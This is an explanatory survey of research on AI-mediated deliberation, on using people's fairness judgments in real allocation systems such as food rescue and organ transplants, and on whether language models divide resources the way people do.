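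Before and after the discussions, people said how much they agreed with a statement such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of discussions and not changing their view in 60%.

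In a comparison experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. But the mediator may not need to be a machine. Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the important thing may be having a common text to respond to. It is also unclear whether people learned something or merely went along with the others, because the measure would be the same in both cases.

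### What happened to minority views

About three-quarters of the discussions in the main experiments began with people on both sides. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of these discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Opinions therefore shifted towards the majority overall, but shifts towards the minority were also common.

Tessler and colleagues measured whose views had shaped the group statements. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, then measured where the opinions and the group statement lay on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so minorities that objected to the first draft had more than proportional influence over the second.

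This measure is limited because a person's position on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with how strongly they said they agreed. A statement can also move towards the minority in tone without giving the minority anything it asked for, as with the speed limits. The machine also relies on the smaller model to predict what each person wants. If the model predicts some people's views less accurately, for example because they don't write standard English, it casts the wrong votes for them in step 4, and a fair voting method will not correct that.

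### A citizens' assembly online

Most of these participants had signed up for paid online studies. Tessler and colleagues therefore worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions through the machine, and agreement rose about as much as it had among the earlier participants.

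Separate groups discussed the same questions, so the researchers could check whether the groups' views moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

One explanation is that the better arguments persuaded people in every group. Another is that the machine's statements were slanted the same way in every group. Tessler and colleagues found no reliable link between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved, although the estimate weakly suggested one. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, the participants heard no expert testimony. The machine also does not check facts, so its statements will repeat mistakes in the opinions they are based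 on.

### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements are too deep for one statement to represent everyone honestly. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short list of statements that together do so. To choose five statements for 100 people, a program looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the list, and assigns it to the 20 people who like it most. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

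The result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which means that no 20 people can all rate their assigned statements below some level while all rating the same missing statement at or above it. To see why, suppose 20 people would all give a missing statement at least 5 points. When the program assigns the first of them, all 20 are still waiting, so it could pick the missing statement, whose 20th-highest rating among those waiting is at least 5. The program must have picked a statement that does at least as well, so everyone it assigned in that round, including that first person, gives their statement 5 or more.

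The proof assumes that the program knows how every person would rate every possible statement and can find the best one. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to approximate both abilities and tested how well it did. Given a person's survey answers, it predicted their rating of a new statement with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. But it struggled to identify people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers grouped similar people with a standard statistical method and used GPT-4o only to write statements for each group. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), describes a more practical system that needs only some text about each person and the desired number of statements, but the version of GPT-4o it used had the same weakness.

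In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used their method to summarize the views of 100 US residents on abortion in five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed unease about abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the overall ratings. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements from the survey answers without the method, so the model accounted for much of the success, rather than the theory.

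The theory still provides a way to check the machine's list. Fish and colleagues suggest that, when the stakes are high, participants should also vote on one another's statements, and the group should reject the list if the votes on any statement reveal a large enough bloc that the list left out. A list like this describes a disagreement more accurately than a single compromise text. But a legislature given these five statements would still have to decide what the law should be.

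### Is agreeing on a text deliberation?

People who use the Habermas Machine don't talk to each other. Each person writes to the machine and reads its replies. Deliberation usually means that people give one another reasons, answer objections and find out who they disagree with, and people can share a document without doing any of that. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, raises this concern. It accepts the machine's statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Sætra and colleagues made a similar point about Democratic AI.

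The experiments cannot resolve this objection because none of them compared the machine with a conversation. In the comparison experiment, people only rated one another's written opinions, which is not a discussion either.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), first presented at a workshop in April 2025, Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They agree that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may fail later if the people who agreed to it do not trust one another. But they argue that people may be franker when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, most participants felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

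The political scientist James Fishkin holds that democracies struggle to combine equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion. Elections provide the first two, while a citizens' assembly provides equal influence and discussion but has few seats. Tessler and colleagues mainly argue that a machine might let many more people take part in something closer to discussion. For 1,000 residents, they imagine 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the text at every level.

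Groups in the 2024 experiments had at most five people, and Tessler and colleagues warn that larger groups might get bland statements that say little. Working in layers could also lose minority views. If two people at every table hold the same opinion and each table's statement leaves it out, the opinion disappears after the first stage, although 200 of the 1,000 residents hold it. Letting these residents also criticize the later drafts would give them a chance to restore it.

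The machine also treats what people write as their real opinions, although real political stakes would give them a reason to exaggerate. The developers call for more research on this problem and suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences so that people can correct any mistakes.

### From agreed wording to actual shares

People can agree on the wording of a principle and still disagree about how it divides the coins. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan used a mediator before playing their game and all approved this text: "People who put more in should get more back, and nobody should do badly because they started with less." Ana could take this to mean that players should be paid in proportion to the coins they contribute, since Ben and Chloe would still finish with more than they started with. Ben could take "put more in" to mean contributing a larger share of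 what one had. In the first round described at the start, when 15 coins became 24, Ana would take home 13 coins under her reading and 9 under Ben's.

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the system, write that it "is not intended to produce binding policies on its own". Their later paper begins with the reform of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation and ended in a formula that weighs ten variables. A statement that medical urgency should count for more would have helped, but someone would still have had to decide how much weight to give it.

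The harvesting experiments avoided this problem because Weidinger and colleagues had already decided what the assistant would do under each principle. That made the choice clear but limited people to two ready-made options. A group could try to combine the two approaches. A mediator would narrow down the possible principles, someone would turn each into an exact rule, and the group would choose among the rules before anyone knew their position. If positions are already known, members could play under each rule and then vote, as in the Democratic AI experiments. Either way, some people may stop agreeing when they see the exact amounts. Ana, for example, approved the text when it could still have meant 13 coins, and she may change her mind when she sees that it means 9.

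## What happened when people's fairness judgments were built into real allocation systems?

Ana and Ben could approve the same sentence because it left the exact shares open. Two research teams in the United States instead asked people to choose between concrete cases, then calculated from the answers how much each consideration should count. One team worked with a charity that gives away surplus food and tested its system on the charity's past donations. The other studied how to match kidney donors with patients and tested its system only in simulation. The charity later adopted a simpler tool. Surveys of priorities also informed a US policy on donated lungs.

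### A vote on every donation

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and caterers with food about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organization to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and that 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this; dispatchers often chose whichever organization was convenient or came to mind. Sending more food to needier places might mean longer drives, because many donors are in wealthier areas.

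Because a charity can't hold a meeting about every donation, Lee and colleagues used virtual democracy, in which a program learns from people's answers how each of them would vote and uses the predicted votes to make the decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues had developed this method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) for self-driving cars facing unavoidable accidents, using answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey.

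The food project had 23 participants, made up of three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, number of clients, recent donations, and the poverty, income and access to food in their neighbourhood. The program then estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, both scaled from 0 to 1. A recipient with 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time scores 1.0, and one with 0.2 for both scores 0.2. The model adds random error to each score, because people don't always choose consistently. The volunteer would choose the first recipient about 79% of the time, given the amount of error that Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, uses in his lecture on the project.

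Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each factor. Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose the rule they had written. Across the 14 with published results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules 78%. One man who worked for a recipient organization kept his own rule although it predicted his answers less well (76% against 90%). He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

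When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were so few employees, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each person from a recipient organization. The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked recipients, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

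### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers' decisions | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per recipient | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single recipient | 59 | 20 |
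| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread donations more evenly, sent more to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. But the comparison favours the models, because the simulation only excluded recipients that were closed or did not accept the type of food, while a real dispatcher also has to deal with organizations that don't answer the phone or turn the food down.

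It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the votes. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32, so a program that chose from a full list of organizations could have spread the food more evenly without consulting anyone. The votes probably explain the shift towards poorer areas, since random selection doesn't depend on poverty. A comparison with weights chosen by the staff alone would have shown what the other groups added.

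The evidence on trust comes from interviews. Participants said that including several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. One volunteer trusted it less after learning that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. There was no comparison group, and people who give up several hours to help design a system may be unusually inclined to trust it. The staff also learned from the exercise that they disagreed about whether to favour large organizations, and that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed.

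### What the charity adopted

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next, but Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only the results on past donations. 412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces to research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. The tool removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then gives a higher rank to those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while, but dispatchers still decide where the food goes. The published description includes no voting by donors, volunteers or recipients.

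The tool does not yet use data on food insecurity because the figures are missing for some of the areas it covers. Its two main ranking factors, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the earlier study. The other groups gave the neighbourhood's needs roughly equal weight. The missing data thus had much the same effect as letting only the staff vote.

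In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest donations have doubled the number they receive since the tool launched. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and does not explain how the figure was calculated. Some of the increase may be unrelated to the tool, because sites selected for an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one anyway.

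### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A person who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. Kidney exchanges find other pairs with the same problem and swap donors. Suppose two patients with blood type B have donors with type A, and a third patient has type A and a donor with type B. The third pair can swap with either of the others, but not both. Either swap produces the same number of transplants, so if an algorithm only maximizes that number, which patient gets the kidney may depend on an arbitrary detail of the software.

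Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break such ties. They asked 100 American online workers which characteristics of patients a policy should and should not consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were the most popular ones to consider. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant judged all 28 pairs of these eight possible patients. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of choice.

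The 8,092 answers went into the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, written here with positive scores, p:

P(patient i over patient j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | No | 1 |
| 30 | One a month | Yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Yes | 0.036 |
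| 70 | One a month | Yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Yes | 0.003 |

The formula predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236). The scores measure how often people agree on a choice, not how much they think is at stake, so a score about four times as high does not mean that the first patient's life is four times as valuable.

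Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because they never asked survey participants to choose between different numbers of patients. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, so it would never help two favoured patients instead of three others. It then picks the solution with that many transplants whose patients have the highest total score.

The researchers compared this algorithm with the ordinary one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, whereas the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order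 (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed. The exact scores therefore matter little as long as they rank patients correctly, but a wrong ranking could keep someone from getting a kidney.

Freedman and colleagues present their study as a demonstration of the method and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say a real system would need more detailed patient descriptions, expert advice, and the involvement of patients, donors and hospital staff.

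### Public priorities in lung policy

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees organ allocation in the United States, consulted more widely when it redesigned the rules for donated lungs. It planned to give each patient a composite score based on medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, biological difficulty in finding a match, whether the patient was a child, whether they had once donated an organ, and how easily the lungs could reach them. Between August and October 2020, it asked the transplant community to compare these attributes with one another, according to its committee's minutes (OPTN, 2020).

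Analysts at UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, also used thousands of past rankings to estimate the priorities implied by the old policy. Closeness between donor and patient had accounted for 81% of the score (OptumHealth Education, 2022). The committee noticed that this differed greatly from the priorities people expressed when asked directly. In the committee's own final exercise, efficient placement received 6%, while being a child received 31% and survival on the waiting list 29% (OPTN, 2021).

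The committee used these answers as a starting point for the policy, and also asked for simulations of four other sets of weights, including one that gave efficient placement 40%. Patients and professionals therefore had some influence on a real allocation system, but officials kept control of the result. The comparison with the old policy was also useful because it showed a priority that few people seem to have wanted.

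### Citizens who set the parameters

*Komitee Equal Shares* gives participants more control over which projects to fund. It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule that gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. If 100 voters share 100,000 euros, each has 1,000. A project that costs 20,000 and has 40 supporters takes 500 from each supporter, leaving them with less for other projects. Because supporters pay only from their own shares, even a large majority can't spend the other voters' money.

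*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a version in which citizens help write the rule as well as vote. A citizens' committee defines the fields it cares about, and these become parameters of the algorithm before it runs. The committee's values have virtual budgets of their own. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share.

### When answers depend on the question

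When one employee of 412 Food Rescue compared pairs of recipients, she cared most about practical matters such as travel time, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. Either resulting model could be seen as representing her, and she chose the one based on her comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel out when a system combines them. That should work for random errors, but if comparing pairs makes everyone more practical, adding voters will not remove the effect.

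Lee and colleagues dealt with this by having people try both methods and showing them where the two models disagreed. This lets people notice their inconsistencies, but it takes time, and eight of the 23 participants did not complete the process. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people tire of being consulted repeatedly if their input changes nothing.

### Which judgments should count?

Some of the characteristics people would use are illegal or wrong to use, and a popularity test is a poor safeguard against them. Freedman and colleagues kept only characteristics that more people wanted to include than to exclude, which ruled out race. But a patient's criminal record passed this test by nine mentions to four, and their contribution to society passed by seven to three. The researchers dropped these two only because other characteristics were more popular.

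Removing a characteristic from the list may not be enough either, because other characteristics can be related to it. Lee and colleagues hid the addresses and types of recipient organizations, which might have revealed their clients' race, gender or age, but neighbourhood poverty can still be related to race. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden biases could remain in their system too.

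The attributes in the lung survey had to be consistent with federal transplant law (OPTN, 2020). This is a better safeguard than a vote on which attributes to include, because people can disagree about how much a legitimate consideration should count without being able to add an illegitimate one.

### Who answers, and who writes the questions

The online workers who ranked kidney patients were not waiting for a kidney, so they were impartial but had little to lose if they answered carelessly. It is also not obvious who should replace them. Freedman and colleagues point out that medical training doesn't help much in deciding whether a patient with small children should come first.

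In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the donated food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that most didn't know how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. These staff knew their clients' needs but also had an interest in getting donations. Lee and colleagues think it would be almost impossible to profit by giving dishonest answers, since each model votes on many unpredictable donations. But staff know their own organization's size and location, and could gain a small advantage in each vote by favouring similar recipients.

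Researchers also shaped the answers before anyone voted. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example in their first survey, which they admit probably made age a more popular answer. They also chose to compare a 30-year-old with a 70-year-old, so we can infer little from their results about how people would choose between patients aged 50 and 55. Letting participants propose and revise the options would reduce this influence, but someone would still have to turn their suggestions into data a program can use.

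### Tie-breaks, overrides and appeals

Using public judgments only to break ties keeps the total number of transplants from falling, but it protects individual patients less than it seems to. Ties were common enough in the simulations that breaking them this way nearly doubled some patients' chances relative to others'. A lottery among tied patients would avoid ranking them by age or drinking habits, but people who think the young should come first would see it as a missed chance to do good.

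A human override helps when the program lacks information. Participants in the food project liked that the dispatcher made the final choice, since a dispatcher may know that one organization makes peach pies. But overrides can also bring back the old habit of giving most of the food to the same few recipients, so the charity would need to check for this.

Appeals would give the people affected some power. A food pantry could ask why it had received nothing for two months, correct its opening hours in the database, or argue that the rule gave too little weight to poverty. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* notes that composite scores make it easier to see how attributes count against one another, so patients would have something specific to challenge. After a successful appeal, the charity can send its next donation to a pantry it has overlooked.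 But a patient who loses a tie can't get back a kidney that has gone to someone else, so patients would need a chance to contest the weights before the exchange uses them.

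## Do language models divide resources as people would?

412 Food Rescue and the lung committee worked to find out what people considered fair. A developer could instead describe the case to a language model and ask for a fair division, but this is reasonable only if the model's answers resemble those of the people affected. Several teams have tested whether they do by having models make or judge a single allocation, rather than play repeated games like the fishery and public goods games described earlier. The models differed from people in most comparisons, but not always in the same direction.

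### Three items and five coins

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from a questionnaire that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people for a 2007 study. Each model answered each problem 100 times. In one problem, three people share 5 coins and three items that can't be split. The table shows what each item is worth to each person, in coins.

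| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Chloe | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets item 1, Ben item 2 and Chloe item 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 coins to them. Giving Ben the 5 coins makes every share worth 45. Of the human respondents, 55.1% chose this division. GPT-4o gave it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

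The equal division leaves Chloe envious, because she values Ana's item at 50 coins. If the 5 coins go to Chloe instead of Ben, nobody envies anyone, and the shares are worth 45 coins to Ana, 40 to Ben and 50 to Chloe. Only 12.7% of people chose this division. Gemini chose it in 4% of its answers, and the other models never did. Giving each item to the person who values it most produces the largest possible total, 140 coins. Chloe then gets items 1 and 3, Ben gets item 2, and Ana gets at most the 5 coins.

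Across the ten problems, people chose equal value far more often than the models did. In a problem with exactly one equal division, 32.6% of people chose it, compared with one of GPT-4o's 100 answers and none of the other models'. The models favoured divisions that were envy-free or efficient (nobody could gain without someone else losing). Claude's answers were envy-free more often than people's (51.1% against 43.8%). Hosseini and Khanna also designed a further set of problems in which money could even out the shares, and GPT-4o was the only one of the four models that often used it that way.

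### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna also let the models choose from four or five ready-made divisions, mostly the ones that people had favoured. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in every problem except the one with 5 coins. But Gemini chose equal divisions in less than 2% of its answers and Llama in less than 1%.

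GPT-4o and Claude apparently picked equal divisions when shown them but had trouble finding them on their own. The models' explanations describe handing out items one at a time to people who value them highly. This can produce an efficient or envy-free division, but it seldom produces an equal one, which usually requires comparing many combinations. Even when instructed to care about equality, GPT-4o minimised inequality in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did.

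Gemini and Llama passed over equal divisions even when the menu included them, so difficulty with searching doesn't explain their results. A designer could have ordinary software list the possible divisions and let a model choose, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the model.

### A high total at the cost of envy

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Cookson, Ebadian and Shah tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger scale, using tens of thousands of randomly generated problems and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. They compared the models with an algorithm that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains, rather than with people.

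Each division's score measures how close it came to envy-freeness up to one good, which compares a person's share with another person's share minus its best item. If Ben values his own share at 35 coins and Ana's share without its best item at 100, that pair scores 35%. The division's score is that of its lowest-scoring pair.

| Average result | Nash algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
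|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness up to one good | 100% | 35% | 36% | 17% |
| Total value, compared with the highest possible | 86% | 92% | 94% | 94% |

The prompt asked only for a fair division. The models' divisions had a slightly higher total than the algorithm's but lost most of its protection against envy. Their scores for avoiding envy fell further when some people valued the goods much more highly overall than others did.

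This seems to contradict Hosseini and Khanna, who found that models often avoid envy. The size of the problems may explain the difference. When there are only a few items, giving each person a favourite often prevents envy. Cookson and colleagues also got more balanced divisions when there were as many items as people. With more items, giving each item to whoever values it most can leave one person with nearly everything. Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, so they had no chance to check a division and correct it.

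Changing the prompt's setting from objects for people to heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams at a company made little difference. The wording of the goal mattered more. When the prompt defined envy-freeness up to one good and asked for it, scores rose, but they still fell as people's valuations diverged. When Cookson and colleagues posed the same task as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, scores stayed steady for GPT-4o and Gemini but not for Claude. For two of the three models, a precise objective worked better without the word "fair", which seems to bring in other ideas about what a good division is.

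### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues put models in the position of someone receiving a share. Each model answered the same questions as the 150 people in an earlier study, who had each judged ten divisions of ten treasures among four pirates. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the player, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This is more than a proportional share, which would be a quarter of the total, or $59.

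People and models ranked the standards of fairness similarly. Both accepted envy-free shares most often, then proportional ones, then those that met only weaker standards such as envy-freeness up to one good. But people accepted this last group about half the time, while most models accepted it much less often and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. A model's stricter standards can harm the people it represents, because when no envy-free division exists, it could turn down a deal they would have accepted.

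The table shows how often, in percent, people and five of the seven main models judged a share fair. The first two columns cover shares that were proportional or met one of two slightly weaker standards. In the last column, a share counts as judged fair if the person or model kept it rather than swapping it.

| | Saw only own share | Saw all shares | Asked if share was acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
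|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

People's judgments changed little when they could see the other shares. The three advanced models (the last three rows of the table) judged more harshly, probably because they were now shown a share worth more to them. People appeared much less satisfied when asked about swapping, but someone can think a share is fair and still want a better one. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the opposite direction.

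Han and colleagues also used another language model to label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek 70B and Phi-4. When asked whether to swap, these models mostly reasoned about their own payoff unless the division was already envy-free. They more often applied a standard of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable. A developer who treats the two questions as interchangeable may therefore change the standard the models apply without noticing.

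The evidence that models are more self-interested than people comes from a version in which players also knew how much the others valued the shares. When a swap would leave both players at least as well off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. The models were mainly less self-sacrificing than people. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped another player at their own expense, which most models never did. Only Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited themselves at another player's expense.

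### Generosity with imaginary money

Models often look more generous than people in the dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a prompt that describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player. The model only has to reply with a whole number, the amount out of $100 to give away.

In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 decisions from GPT-5, Grok-4, YandexGPT 5 Pro, GigaChat 2 Max and Qwen3 235B about how much of $10 to give away. The models gave an average of $3.57 when playing the role of a man and $4.18 when playing the role of a woman. In the 1998 experiment used for comparison, men gave $0.82 and women gave $1.60.

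The size of this gap depends on the human benchmark. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a human average of 28% of the endowment, taken from many experiments. The models in the Russian study also gave more than 28%, but the gap is much smaller with this benchmark. Parshakov's team also found that models took money from the other player 29% less often than people did when the rules allowed it, according to the newspaper article *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* ("AI models are far readier than people to help with money"; Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Parshakov warned against calling this altruism in the human sense, because the models have no preferences or emotions of their own.

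Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* and found that DeepSeek-R1 almost always kept everything in the dictator game. Five others (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. A person worried about refusal would do the reverse, so these models' generosity probably did not come from thinking through the consequences.

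A model can be generous in the dictator game and self-interested in the pirate game because it makes a different choice in each. In the dictator game, it decides how much to share, and its training text contains many examples of people sharing equally. In the pirate game's swap question, it chooses which share to take. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made larger ultimatum offers than people in Polachek's experiment but more selfish swaps than people in Han's. Its offers may have reflected caution rather than kindness, but in either case they did not predict its swaps.

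Bin Tareaf tested more directly whether models were repeating familiar results. In his version of the ultimatum game, players split 100 points and a responder who refuses gets 40, so refusing any lower offer earns more points. Of twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download), only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold at 40. Qwen3 32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to people's threshold in the ordinary game. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Each model was small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

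### One kidney and no hesitation

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine language models on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The human answers used for comparison came from earlier studies, including the one by Freedman and colleagues. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*).

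Models agreed with most people when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, but often differed when the choice involved a trade-off. People tend to favour younger patients, but Freedman's scores imply that about two-thirds would choose a healthy 70-year-old who seldom drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age and health. Claude 3.5 Haiku differed from most people even on a single trait, because it preferred patients with fewer dependants.

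The models were also more decisive than people. In one set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the models. People regularly chose to flip a coin when that was an option, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that an organisation using one model for many decisions would get that model's answer every time. This is their reply to the objection that it is unfair to compare 60 answers from one model with the answers of many people, since one person asked 60 times would also be fairly consistent. The objection applies less to the coin flips, because individual people chose to flip a coin when the models would not.

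### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can make models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 choices by 132 people about who should get a kidney, then tested them on later choices by the same people. The most improved model, Qwen3 14B, went from 58% to 77% accuracy, and from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was also an option. But a decision tree, a much simpler program that checks a series of facts about the patients, did about as well (78% and 64%).

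The trained models started flipping coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Han and colleagues had less success with the pirate game. Phi-4 improved on the question about acceptable shares, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the swap question fell by more than 40%. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of human data. This is plausible because each pirate problem had ten items and four shares, while the kidney patients differed in only three traits. In both studies, models learned people's usual choices more easily than they learned when people would hesitate or disagree.

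### From one generation to the next

Many of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Polachek's experiment shows that a successor can behave very differently. In the ultimatum game, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered much less than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offered more. GPT-4o gave more in the dictator game than it offered in the ultimatum game, and GPT-5.1 did the opposite.

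Newer models are not necessarily more like people. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model that Han and colleagues tested, matched individual people's judgments 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests for every model they plan to use.

### What should "aligned" mean?

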